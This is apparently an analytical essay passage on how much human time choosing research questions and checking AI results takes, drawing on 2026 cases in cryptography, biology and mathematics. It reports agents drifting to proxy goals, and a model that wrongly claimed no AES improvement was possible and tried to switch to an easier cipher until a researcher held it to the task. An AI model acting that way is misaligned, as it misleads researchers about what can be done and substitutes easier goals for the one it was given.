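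With today's agents, people have to make decisions at a much more detailed level. *Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren et al., 2026) describes six months in which senior researchers ran AI agents on 26 projects, from robotics to earth science. The agents could keep experiments going for weeks, but the researchers reviewed the projects several times a day and repeatedly changed their direction. In one project, a small language model scored zero on three groups of programming tasks, and the agent proposed switching to a larger model. The senior researcher kept the small one, and an audit later found that the scoring program had failed to extract the model's answers. In another, an agent studying simulated cloth had set four of six parameters to zero and proposed searching the other two more finely. The researcher pointed out that nothing justified the zeros and told it to fit all six.

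These interventions take a lot of effort, and Sun and colleagues note that they limit how many projects one scientist can supervise. But in Liang's terms, the researchers were mostly doing correction (catching mistakes) rather than specification (revealing preferences they had failed to mention). An agent that had chosen its own question could have trusted the same faulty scoring program, and someone would still have had to notice. Of the four terms in Liang's formula, only ν, the effort of telling the AI what people want, clearly disappears when the AI chooses for itself. However, in 122 of the 248 corrections that Sun and colleagues collected, the agent had drifted to a different claim or a proxy for the real goal. If agents could choose their own questions, some of that drift might count as a change of topic rather than a mistake.

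An AI that learned during the task could also keep the human work small. Suppose a person must supply, on average, all of the first decision, half of the second, a third of the third and so on. A project with 1,000 decisions would then need about seven human answers, and one with a million would need only about 14. Liang thinks this is the most likely way for the model to fail, but as of March 2026 knew of no system that learned like this. Drexler's proposal that systems share what they learn from human advice would help across projects. Liang replies that this makes some novel decisions routine but leaves the rest needing as much human work as before.

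Sun and colleagues provide a rough test of whether agents can learn from a project's history. They showed AI models the agent's original plan and the human-corrected one, and asked which to pursue. Given the project's records up to that point, the best model chose the corrected plan 63.5% of the time, compared with 73.4% for researchers new to the project. At medium reasoning effort, every model did worse with the records than without them. An agent learning on the job would have to learn from such records, so this is a bad sign for that approach, at least with those models. The percentages don't measure research judgement in general, because Sun and colleagues kept mainly the cases on which the models' answers varied.

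The clearest way to keep human work from growing is to set goals that a machine can check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that for tasks such as mathematical proofs, automated checking can replace trust in whoever did the work. Liang agrees that human effort can stay constant if people can specify the whole objective and a machine can tell whether the AI has met it, as in predicting protein structures or optimising chip designs. Much of the basic AI research in Drexler's argument can be checked in the same way, since a program can measure whether a new algorithm runs faster. Liver fibrosis is different because the miniature livers can show reduced scarring but not whether patients would be better off.

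*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) objects that even a valid deduction or a confirmed prediction leaves questions that need accountable human judgement. That seems right, but these questions arise for each result people want to rely on, not for each step the machine took. If a system tries a million proofs and one works, people have only one theorem to consider.

### Many people choosing at once

Even if the human work grows, more people could share it. But Bisht and colleagues argue that computation can run in parallel while human judgement "must be applied sequentially", which makes it a binding constraint on scientific progress. They give this as a reason to want autonomous AI scientists. The argument appears in an appendix they call speculative, and they offer no evidence for it.

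The claim is most plausible for one person, who can think properly about only one question at a time. Even then, the machines need not stop. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share a person who is only sometimes available. When an agent lacks a piece of information, such as an unstated preference, it can search old records, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the records, and each search would find it half the time if it were there, the first search has a 25% chance of success. If earlier searches fail, the chance falls to 17% for the second and 10% for the third, so at some point it makes sense to ask.

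In simulations, the team's method for coordinating these choices cut the combined penalty for delays, searches and interruptions by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules. But Wang and colleagues also found that an agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask sooner, because it can keep working until the answer arrives. The person may then get more questions, even though less work is held up waiting for their answers.

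Drexler and Liang can therefore both be right about the same laboratory, because Drexler's argument is about delay and Liang's is about human hours. People can avoid delaying the machines even as their own work grows, until they run out of time and the machines have to wait for them. Some heavy users of coding agents may already be near that point. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that a growing number say supervising several fast-moving AI projects at once leaves them "mentally fried".

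Across science as a whole, human judgement happens in parallel, since thousands of laboratories choose questions at the same time. Sharing a single task is harder because people have to coordinate. Liang models this with a penalty that rises with the size of the team and with how much its machines produce. In one example, the best team without AI has 100 people and takes 100 units of time. With agents that make each person ten times as productive, the best team has 18 people and takes 55 units. The exact figures depend on the penalty Liang chose, but coordination is a much smaller problem when the questions are independent.

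Extra people help least when each question depends on the answer to the one before. If a person needs a week to choose each of ten such questions, choosing them all takes ten weeks, however many colleagues are available. The colleagues could prepare questions in advance for every possible result, but the number of questions grows quickly. With two possible results per experiment, preparing for the next three experiments means writing 14 questions and using three, while preparing for the next ten means writing 2,046 and using ten.

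An AI choosing its own questions would also have to wait for each answer, because the next question depends on it, but the AI could choose faster. If it took an hour to choose each question and humans took a week, human choice would add almost ten weeks to a chain of ten questions.

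## How long does choosing the question take?

The week and the hour in that example are only illustrations. Few people have measured how long scientists take to choose a question. A survey of eight biomedical researchers provides one of the few sets of figures that cover whole projects.

### Eight biomedical projects

Hebenstreit and colleagues, who devised the 36-month example, asked eight senior researchers each to divide the duration of a project they had led, from conception to publication in a high-impact journal, among nine tasks. The projects lasted 36 to 118 months, averaging 72. Generating ideas and hypotheses took one to eight months, averaging 3.75, or about 5% of the total. If only that part stayed at its old speed, Amdahl's law would cap the average project's speed-up at 19 times. The share ranged from 2.5% to 10% across projects, so their individual caps range from 40 times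 down to 10.

This category doesn't match problem-setting exactly. It includes forming hypotheses, developing theory and judging feasibility, and a laboratory could hand some of that work to AI once a person has chosen the question. It leaves out reading the literature, which took 2.9 months on average, though someone who hands over all the reading may choose questions badly. It also leaves out designing experiments, which took 4.6 months and which people would still do themselves if they insisted on choosing every experiment.

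Scientists who give advice on choosing problems think their colleagues do it too fast. Michael Fischbach, a bioengineer at Stanford, wrote in *Problem choice and decision trees in science and engineering*, published in *Cell* in 2024, that researchers often take days to choose a problem and years to solve it. Uri Alon, a systems biologist at the Weizmann Institute, described a rule in his 2009 essay *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem* that new students and postdocs may not commit to a problem until three months have passed. Neither figure is a measurement, but they show how much the human share depends on what counts as choosing. The table applies each figure to a 72-month project and takes Fischbach's "days" to mean five days.

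| What people keep | Time | Human share | Cap on the speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quick choice, as Fischbach describes it | 5 days | 0.2% | About 440 |
| A choice under Alon's rule | 3 months | 4% | 24 |
| Ideas and hypotheses, survey average | 3.75 months | 5% | 19 |
| The same, plus reading | 6.6 months | 9% | 11 |
| The same, plus reading and experiment design | 11.3 months | 16% | 6 |

These differences hardly matter at today's speeds. Hebenstreit and colleagues assume that 2025 AI systems make everything else twice as fast, which would speed up the whole project 2.0 times in the first row, 1.9 in the third and 1.7 in the last. The differences would matter a great deal if everything else became a hundred times faster.

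The survey figures could be too high or too low. Each researcher's nine tasks add up exactly to the length of the project, so the figures are in calendar time, and a senior scientist who spends three months forming an idea also teaches, runs other projects and answers email. The working time, which limits throughput, must be shorter. But the figures could also be too low, because all eight projects ended in a prominent journal and the survey leaves out time the same people spent on questions they gave up.

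Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked what would limit how much advanced AI speeds up research. Five of the eight called human strategic direction a minor or insignificant limit, and the other three called it a major one. They worried more about ethical judgement, which five rated a major limit. All eight thought the scientific community's ability to assimilate the new tools would be at least a moderate limit. Four called it major and two called it crucial. If they are right about assimilation, science would be slow to benefit from faster research no matter who chose the questions, so the delay from human choice would matter less.

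Eight people are too few to settle any of this. If one of the five had answered "major" instead, the group would have split evenly on strategic direction. They were also guessing about AI that did not exist yet, and one of them cautioned against putting much weight on the guesses.

The same researcher described a project that lost 12 months to optimising the wrong thing, more than three times as long as the average project spent on ideas. The researcher wasn't sure that an AI with human-level intellect would have avoided the mistake. If an extra month of thought had prevented it, the project would have saved a net 11 months, which is Alon's argument for choosing slowly.

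However, the argument depends on the work being slow. If machines did the same 12 months of work 25 times faster, the mistake would waste about two weeks, and a month of thought to prevent it would no longer save time. It might still save money, since the researcher warned that an automated laboratory running day and night could waste funds faster than people do. But where a wrong choice shows up quickly, people working with fast machines have good reason to deliberate less than Alon recommends, and they would still choose the question themselves.

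### Choices that institutions make

A scientist who has picked a question usually needs someone else to agree to pay for it. The survey's nine tasks don't include applying for money. Blekhman estimates that it takes 12 to 18 months from submitting a grant application to receiving the grant. Adding this to the 72 months would raise the share of time spent on choosing to between 19% and 24%, and lower the cap on the speed-up to a factor of four or five.

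That calculation assumes that no other work happens during the wait and that each grant pays for one project. Many laboratories have several overlapping grants, so waiting for one rarely stops all work. Working time is a better measure of the burden. In *On the time spent preparing grant proposals*, a 2013 study of Australian researchers, Herbert, Barnett and colleagues estimated that the 3,727 proposals in one year's round of medical research funding took 550 working years to prepare. The average proposal took 34 working days and about one in five won funding, so researchers spent roughly 170 working days preparing proposals for each grant awarded. These estimates exclude the time spent by reviewers and panel members.

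So the institutional part of choosing may well take more work than the scientist's own part. But applicants spent only some of those 170 days deciding what to find out. They also had to describe methods, justify budgets and persuade strangers, and four-fifths of the effort went into proposals that failed.

Letting AI choose the questions also might not remove much of this burden. Someone would still have to decide which laboratory gets the money, unless funders handed that decision to AI too. And funders could cut most of the burden while humans still chose the questions, for example by choosing a broad aim, paying a laboratory for ten years and letting its scientists set the questions. Ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average, according to studies that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, but a trial on patients would need it whether a human or an AI thought of the trial.

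### What people contribute when AI does the research

Human and machine input are easier to compare when machines do nearly all the execution. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers. One researcher worked with Claude Mythos Preview over a week. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model use. The human input was mostly project management, such as advice on how to track ideas or which software libraries to use for checking.

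The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in the kind of cryptography HAWK uses. If directing such a project doesn't take a specialist, laboratories can find more people to do it and so run more projects.

In a second project in the same account, a researcher kept to the question when the model tried to change it. The target was AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, which scrambles data in ten rounds. Cryptographers often study weaker versions with fewer rounds. At first the model replied that nobody could improve on existing attacks, and it found nothing. The researcher told it to try harder, then asked why it wasn't attacking the seven-round version. Over the next three days the researcher sent only three substantive messages, each a sentence or two long. In them, the researcher told the model to stop looking for simple attacks, refused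 its request to switch to a different cipher, and again asked for hard findings instead of easy ones. The model then found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

Human choice added almost no delay in this case, because these messages took minutes to write. Nearly all they did was set the target and define what would count as a worthwhile answer. If the model had chosen, it would have moved to an easier cipher.

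People left more of the choice of questions to the AI Scientist, a system that writes machine-learning papers. Jeff Clune, one of its developers, told Scientific American (*An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*) that the team gave it only a general direction, such as finding something interesting to study about how AI learns. The system chose its own questions within that direction. The team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop, which accepted one.

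At the other extreme, people can specify a great deal before the machines start. For Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, staff chose the target proteins, and Claude designed binders, which are molecules that attach to a particular target. Staff also supplied a protocol of about 16,000 words, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*. Much of it presumably concerned method, and a laboratory can reuse a protocol, so the effort per question falls with each new target. If a protocol took 80 hours to write and was used for 40 targets, it would add two hours to each.

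The table sets these projects beside a search for new enzymes, also by Anthropic. It leaves out the time people spent checking results.

| Project | What people supplied | What the machines did |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | A general direction | Produced a paper in 15 hours, for about $140 |
| Enzyme search | One research brief | Ran 949 agent sessions in 21.5 hours and filed 19 reports |
| HAWK | The target, and advice from one researcher over a week | Worked for 60 hours, for about $100,000 |
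| Seven-round AES | The target, the software set-up and a handful of short messages | Worked for about a week, for about $100,000 |
| Protein binders | The targets and a 16,000-word protocol | Worked for 48 hours, with up to 12,500 hours of processor time |

The middle column, which looks small beside the right-hand one, mostly lists what people typed. Anthropic reports that the model spent 60 hours on HAWK, but not how long people spent deciding to attack it. One eight-hour day of deciding would have added 13% to the turnaround, and a working week of reading about possible targets would have added two-thirds. If a later model could do the same work in six hours, even the single day would more than double the turnaround.

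The same goes for money. If the researcher's week cost $5,000, that would be about 5% of the total cost of HAWK, close to the share of time that biomedical researchers spent on ideas. If the model's part cost $1,000 instead of $100,000, the researcher would account for more than 80% of the total.

### The dispute over the enzyme search

People disagree about how much human direction the enzyme search had. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Constantin (2026) describes the procedure in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. The team gave the agents a single brief, to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent planned and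 ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. The discovery came from one of these side tasks, when an agent reading raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme noticed evenly spaced repeats like those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that led to modern gene editing.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist from the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team had already found the same pattern and had discussed its unpublished work with Claude. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested (Hunt, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking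 controversy*, 2026).

Human direction took 4% of the combined human and AI time if Anthropic's scientists wrote the brief in an hour, but 65% if they spent a 40-hour week working out where to look. Mestre's suspicion is not evidence that they spent that long, and the 21.5 hours without human input fit Anthropic's account. But those hours began after the brief was finished, so we can't infer from them how much thought went into it. Whoever wrote the brief already knew that reverse transcriptases were a promising place to look, since bacteria often use them against viruses.

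Some biologists also doubt that the search had answered anything yet. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post in which a biologist argued that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part, and that the discovery lies in working out what the cluster does. Anthropic doesn't know what this one does, so on that view the agents spent 21.5 hours finding a good question.

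People then had to pick it out of the 19 reports the agents filed. Constantin doesn't say how long this took, but if a scientist needed an hour to read and assess each report, the whole set would take 19 hours, nearly as long as the search. If people still do the choosing, letting AI propose questions may therefore save them less time than the one-line brief suggests.

### Choices that came to nothing

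Companies publish their successes, and a success makes the choice of question look quick and obvious. Anthropic began looking at other ciphers only after the HAWK and AES results, and says some of the later attacks are improvements of less than tenfold. Its account doesn't include the number of targets its researchers considered and dropped before HAWK.

The human share of the time rises when people consider and reject ideas before any machine starts, but not necessarily when projects fail. Suppose choosing a question takes a day, execution takes ten, and one project in four succeeds. Each success then takes four days of choosing and 40 of machine work, so the ratio is still one to ten. But if people also spend a day on each of nine rejected ideas for every one they pursue, choosing takes as long as execution. The Australian grant figures fit this pattern, because most of the proposed questions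 never got funding for an experiment.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, are unusually open about what they discarded. They tried to have AI agents carry a machine-learning study from idea to finished paper with as little human help as possible. The agents generated ideas by combining pairs of recent papers from a pool of more than 135, and AI reviewers helped draw up a shortlist. Before choosing the final four ideas, the team asked the researchers who wrote the original papers whether the ideas were good and feasible. Three of the four projects failed, and the fourth produced a paper that was accepted by a conference for AI-written research.

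For that paper, Trehan and Chopra estimated that AI did at least 95% of the experimental design, execution and writing. They gave a lower estimate for hypothesis development, 50% to 95%, because people had defined where to search. So even in a project meant to be autonomous, the human work was concentrated at the start, and much of it went into ideas that failed. People also ended most of the failed experiments, although the system had an agent for revising them.

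Counting only the prompts for each run also misses work that people do once for many runs. Trehan and Chopra point out that AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves algorithms, needs a human expert to define in advance how it should measure success.

### Drawing on a stock of questions

The HAWK attack took little effort to direct, partly because other people had already done most of the problem-setting. The US standards agency, NIST, called for new signature schemes in 2022, and the designers of HAWK published theirs so that others could look for flaws. Experts then examined it for two years. Earlier research had also proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure could use it in an attack, but had not settled whether finding one was feasible. The model found one. The tools it needed mostly existed already. *some notes about anthropics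 new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that the attack extends well-known methods without fundamentally new mathematics.

The other precedents that Anthropic mentions have a similar history. Google's models solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, OpenAI's settled the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős raised in 1946, and Claude settled the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026, which took mostly one prompt per problem, also used questions that people had already written down. Anyone can now pick a famous open problem in a minute, because it has a precise statement and generations of mathematicians have agreed that it is worth solving.

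The work of building up the existing stock of good questions is already done. While that stock lasts, choosing from it takes little time, and people lose almost nothing by continuing to choose. But machines may use up good questions faster than people add them.

Suppose a field has 1,000 good open problems, and its scientists add 20 a year. If the field also solves 20 a year, the number of open problems stays the same. If AI solves 200 a year, the number falls by 180 a year and reaches zero in about five and a half years. After that, the field can solve only 20 a year, however fast the AI is, because its scientists pose only 20.

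This overlooks the questions that answers raise. If every two answers lead to one new question worth pursuing, the 200 answers bring in 100 new questions, the stock shrinks by only 80 a year, and it lasts twelve and a half years. In general, if people pose p questions a year independently and each answer leads to k more, the field can keep up a rate of

p / (1 − k)

answers a year once the stock has gone. With p at 20, that is 40 answers a year if k is 0.5, and 200 if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the stock never runs out.

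Nobody seems to have measured k, and the cases are only suggestive. The enzyme search left open what the system does. Work on weakened ciphers produces follow-up questions almost automatically, since whoever breaks seven rounds can ask about eight. After AES, Anthropic's researchers turned to 13 of the 24 rounds of the cipher LEA and six of the 32 rounds of the cipher Serpent. Choosing the next target in such a series takes no time. But these are the questions that people least need to choose, and a series can become dull long before it ends.

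The remaining problems will also get harder, because machines solve the easier ones first. The stock of ready-made questions would then last longer, but only because discovery had slowed. It would slow just as much for an AI that chose its own questions, since that AI would draw on the same stock for as long as it could. Whether humans or AI choose matters most after the good ready-made questions run out and someone has to come up with new ones. We can therefore infer little from the successes of 2026 about how much human choice would slow discovery at that point.

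The Vienna survey may be a better guide to that situation, because most of its researchers presumably had to form their own questions. If 1,000 scientists each spend 3.75 months choosing a question and then 68 months answering it, together they start about 170 questions a year. If AI takes over all the execution and the scientists only choose questions, they can start 3,200 a year. This 19-fold increase is the same as Amdahl's cap on the speedup of a single project.

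## How much human time does checking the results take?

The 1,000 scientists in that calculation only choose questions. If checking each answer took them another month, they could handle about 2,500 questions a year instead of 3,200. Recent mathematics suggests that checking can take far more human time than choosing.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose AI systems produce 100 results a week, and reviewers have 360 hours a week to check them. At six hours a result, the reviewers check 60, and the other 40 join a queue. After a year, about 2,080 results are waiting, and a new one has to wait 35 weeks. If the AI becomes twice as fast, the queue grows by 140 a week, but reviewers still check only 60. As long as results arrive faster than reviewers can check them, the queue grows without limit, and producing results faster doesn't increase the number checked.

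Delays begin before that point, because results arrive unevenly and some take longer to read than others. In the simplest model from queueing theory, where arrivals and reading times vary at random, the average result spends 1/(μ − λ) weeks waiting and under review, with μ the number of results reviewers can check in a week and λ the number that arrive. If reviewers can check 60 results a week, the average is less than a day when 50 arrive each week, a week when 59 arrive, and ten weeks when 59.9 arrive. Near the limit, small savings in reading time therefore shorten the delay considerably. If reviewers needed five hours per result instead of six, they could check 72 a week, and with 59 arriving the average would fall from a week to about half a day.

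Mathematics has several such queues in sequence, so a tool that clears one mostly moves the backlog to the next. Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) predicts that AI-generated proofs will accumulate faster than anyone can verify them, and verified proofs faster than anyone can write them up readably. Readable papers would then overwhelm the volunteers who referee them, and mathematicians would be unable to absorb all those that were published. Tao calls this "proof indigestion".

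If ranking results by machine took little effort, though, reviewers could read only the 60 most promising each week instead of reading them in order of arrival. Generating results faster would then help, because the best 60 of 200 results are probably better than the best 60 of 100.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. The manuscripts contain solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) finds that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems it attempted.

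OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. By 10 October another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722, but that figure isn't an error rate because hardly anyone could have read many of the papers in four days.

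About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. The rest need a human reader or some other kind of check. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an average of six hours per peer review. At that rate, reading all 722 manuscripts once would take 4,332 hours, or 108 forty-hour weeks. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, while reading the two manuscripts that go with an average problem would take nearly 12 hours.

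Six hours is also far too short for the hardest papers. One is a 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced. Reading it in six hours would allow less than two minutes a page. Another paper settles whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. It is only 62 pages long but depends on two other new papers in the same release.

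Mathematicians have sometimes needed years to check a single proof. Grigori Perelman posted the first part of his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002, and other mathematicians were still completing detailed accounts of it in 2006. Referees spent about four years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and ended up "99% certain" it was correct. Most papers are much easier to check. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, imagines a mathematician spending several days on an AI proof, finding a gap, repairing it and rewriting the argument. At three eight-hour days each, the 722 manuscripts would take one person 17,328 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work.

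Even that is not much for a whole profession, since it averages less than two hours for each of 10,000 mathematicians. The work can't be divided equally, though, because only a few specialists can read any given paper, and they have their own research to do. Mathematicians could still absorb a single release of this size over a few months, but weekly releases would be harder to keep up with.

### How many answers survive an expert's reading

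The time people spend to get a useful answer depends on how many useless ones they read to find it. If reading an answer takes c hours and a fraction y of the answers are useful, people spend c/y hours for each useful answer.

Google DeepMind measured this fraction in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). The team gave an AI system 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. An AI verifier narrowed the answers to 212 candidates, and mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of them. They found 137 fundamentally wrong. The other 63 were technically correct, but 50 answered a reading of the problem that made it trivial or that Erdős can't have intended. That left 13 useful answers, and most of those problems already had solutions in the literature.

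If each of the 200 answers had taken six hours to assess, the mathematicians would have spent 1,200 hours, or 92 hours for each useful answer. The actual time may be lower, because an expert can sometimes dismiss a wrong proof in minutes. It would have been much higher without the AI verifier, which rejected the answers to nearly 500 problems before the mathematicians saw them. The verifier may also have rejected some good answers, but someone would have to read the rejected answers to find out.

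OpenAI had a higher success rate on a smaller set. It attempted all ten research problems that experts set for the First Proof challenge. dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after expert feedback, the company considered at least five of its attempts likely to be correct. OpenAI had also been confident in a sixth, but it was wrong.

Outside mathematics, people can rarely judge a whole report as right or wrong. Kosmos, an AI research system, spends up to 12 hours analysing a dataset and reading the literature before it writes a report. For *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), independent scientists assessed 102 statements from three reports and judged 79% of them accurate. Accuracy was 86% for statements based on data analysis and 82% for statements from the literature, but only 58% for those that combined evidence into an interpretation, which is what a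 scientist would use to choose the next question.

| What people assessed | Number assessed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to Erdős problems | 200 | 63 technically correct, 13 of them useful |
| OpenAI's answers to First Proof | 10 | At least 5 likely correct |
| Statements in Kosmos reports | 102 | 81 accurate |

An accuracy of 79% saves scientists less reading than they might expect. If each of a report's 20 statements independently has a 79% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is about 1%. On average, about four are wrong, and a scientist who wants to rely on the report still has to find them.

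These rates describe particular systems on particular tasks, and newer models do better. The 9% from OpenAI's October release isn't comparable, because it is a share of all problems attempted, including attempts that produced no result and that a reader never sees.

### Proofs that nobody reads

*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) argues that the October release used up human attention without adding to mathematical knowledge. The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton made a related argument with Alan Perlis in 1979, against attempts to prove computer programs correct. In their view, a theorem becomes part of mathematics through a social process in which people read, criticise and simplify the proof and use its ideas elsewhere. AI makes new proofs very easy to produce, but people have no more time to read them than before. With the release, a company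 is therefore asking mathematicians to put aside their own research and sort through its output without pay.

Their objections to computer-checked proofs concern specification, regress and utility. Specification means writing the problem in a form that a computer can check. A mistake there produces a valid proof of the wrong statement. Euler's formula holds for many solids with flat faces: the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, equals 2. But the total is 0 for a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. Mathematicians took about a century to work out which solids the formula covers, and a proof checker could not have done that for them.

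Regress is the problem of who checks the checker. Lean is software, and DeMillo and Lipton point to bugs, discovered in the summer of 2026, that led it to accept false proofs. One was a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. An independent checker also missed the errors. If a false statement got into a shared library of proofs, anyone could use it to prove anything.

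Their objection about utility would apply even if the checker and the specification were perfect. They say that a proof people can't read provides one bit of information, that the theorem is true. It doesn't teach anyone a method or suggest what to try next.

They propose that AI companies submit single results to meetings of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable abstracts, and send someone to explain each one and answer questions. This would limit the backlog, because whoever produced the result would have to understand it first, but it would do so by slowing the flow of results to the speed at which people can present them.

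The argument about attention is persuasive, since a faster model doesn't give mathematicians more hours. Parts of the case against formal checking are weaker. DeMillo and Lipton write that anyone who accepts a checked proof must trust the model's hidden reasoning, but a formal check doesn't depend on how the model found the proof. They also treat OpenAI's withdrawals as evidence that the automated process is fragile. None of the three withdrawn papers had any Lean code, so the withdrawals are better evidence of what happens without formal verification.

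A bug in the proof checker is dangerous but takes unusually little human time to deal with. Once someone fixes the bug, a computer can recheck every existing proof without anyone having to reread it. A wrong definition is harder to find because rechecking the proofs doesn't reveal it.

Knowing that a theorem is true can be useful even to people who never read the proof. Mathematicians often prove results on the condition that some conjecture holds. According to Leech and colleagues, the new theorem about the zeta function makes many such results unconditional, and other papers have already built on it. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, single out OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture as a result that contributed to understanding. But they also call most of the written explanations in the October release impenetrable, so they share much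 of DeMillo and Lipton's complaint.

### What a formal check leaves to people

Formal verification replaces the most laborious part of a referee's job, checking that each step of a proof follows from the last. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, shows how much work this can save. Avigad and colleagues write that the proof's text is mostly incomprehensible but that little doubt remains about the result. Without the proof assistant Lean, specialists would have had to decipher the text to learn whether the theorem was true.

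Ordinary mathematicians can use the same method. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) shows how anyone who subscribes to a leading AI model can verify their own papers. If journals asked for this before sending a paper to referees, authors and their computers would do the checking that referees do now.

Someone still has to make sure that the computer checked the intended statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives a two-line example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A careless Lean version uses natural numbers, which include zero in Lean. An expert would see at a glance that this version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

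To check a result, people often need to read only a small part of it. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an earlier OpenAI release, came with a Lean proof of each result and kept the statements in separate files. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) counted 21.6 million bytes of proof and 57,000 bytes of statements, a ratio of 379 to 1. A person could read the statements in a day or so, but OpenAI's own records show that no human expert in the field had checked them.

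Some statements take much longer to check because they depend on definitions that aren't in Lean's standard library. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Xena, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem's formal statement means. At a minute a line, checking them would take about 93 hours. But people would need to do this only once, because every later theorem about the same groups could reuse the definitions.

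Readers must also compare the formal statement with the paper. Of the 290 theorems in the October release that had Lean code, about 38 came with code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed the code covered more, but anyone who saw that the paper "had Lean code" could easily have assumed the computer had checked the main result.

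Lean does not explain the proof or help with the separate judgement of whether the theorem matters. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) points out that libraries maintained by AI agents can grow faster than anyone can read them, and that it is unclear what it would mean for mathematicians to know a result that none of them has read.

Some journals require people to read part of a computer-assisted proof. The *Annals of Mathematics* considers such proofs of exceptionally important theorems only if referees check the human part in the traditional way, according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). The rule dates from the time of Hales's proof, when people wrote everything except the computer calculations. The journal will have to decide what counts as the human part when a model has written the whole proof.

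### AI reviewers and maps of results

Another AI can look for mistakes first in work that has no formal proof. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich describes a study in which a model extracted the main theorems from mathematics papers and searched for counterexamples. The model reported major errors in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, and in 1.5% of 137 papers from August and September.

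Gehrunger thinks some authors had begun to check their drafts with AI and correct the errors it found. If so, AI review is already saving referees work. But more of the recent papers were partly written by AI, and he adds that a model may find it harder to spot errors in AI-written arguments. In that case, some errors remain, and a human reader would have to find them.

The later figure represents only two papers. At the earlier rate there would have been about eight, so the fall is probably not due to chance, but two papers are too few to give a precise rate. Searching for counterexamples also catches only false theorems, so it would miss a broken proof of a true theorem. AI review therefore seems most useful for finding papers that people needn't read yet because they contain an error the author should fix first.

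Software can also help people choose which papers to check in a large collection. The AI research system FARS wrote more than 166 papers in 417 hours in early 2026, about one every two and a half hours. Reading 166 papers at six hours each would take a person about 25 working weeks. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) presents a tool that displays the papers as a map, groups them by topic, tracks recurring weaknesses and highlights the most novel papers for expert review.

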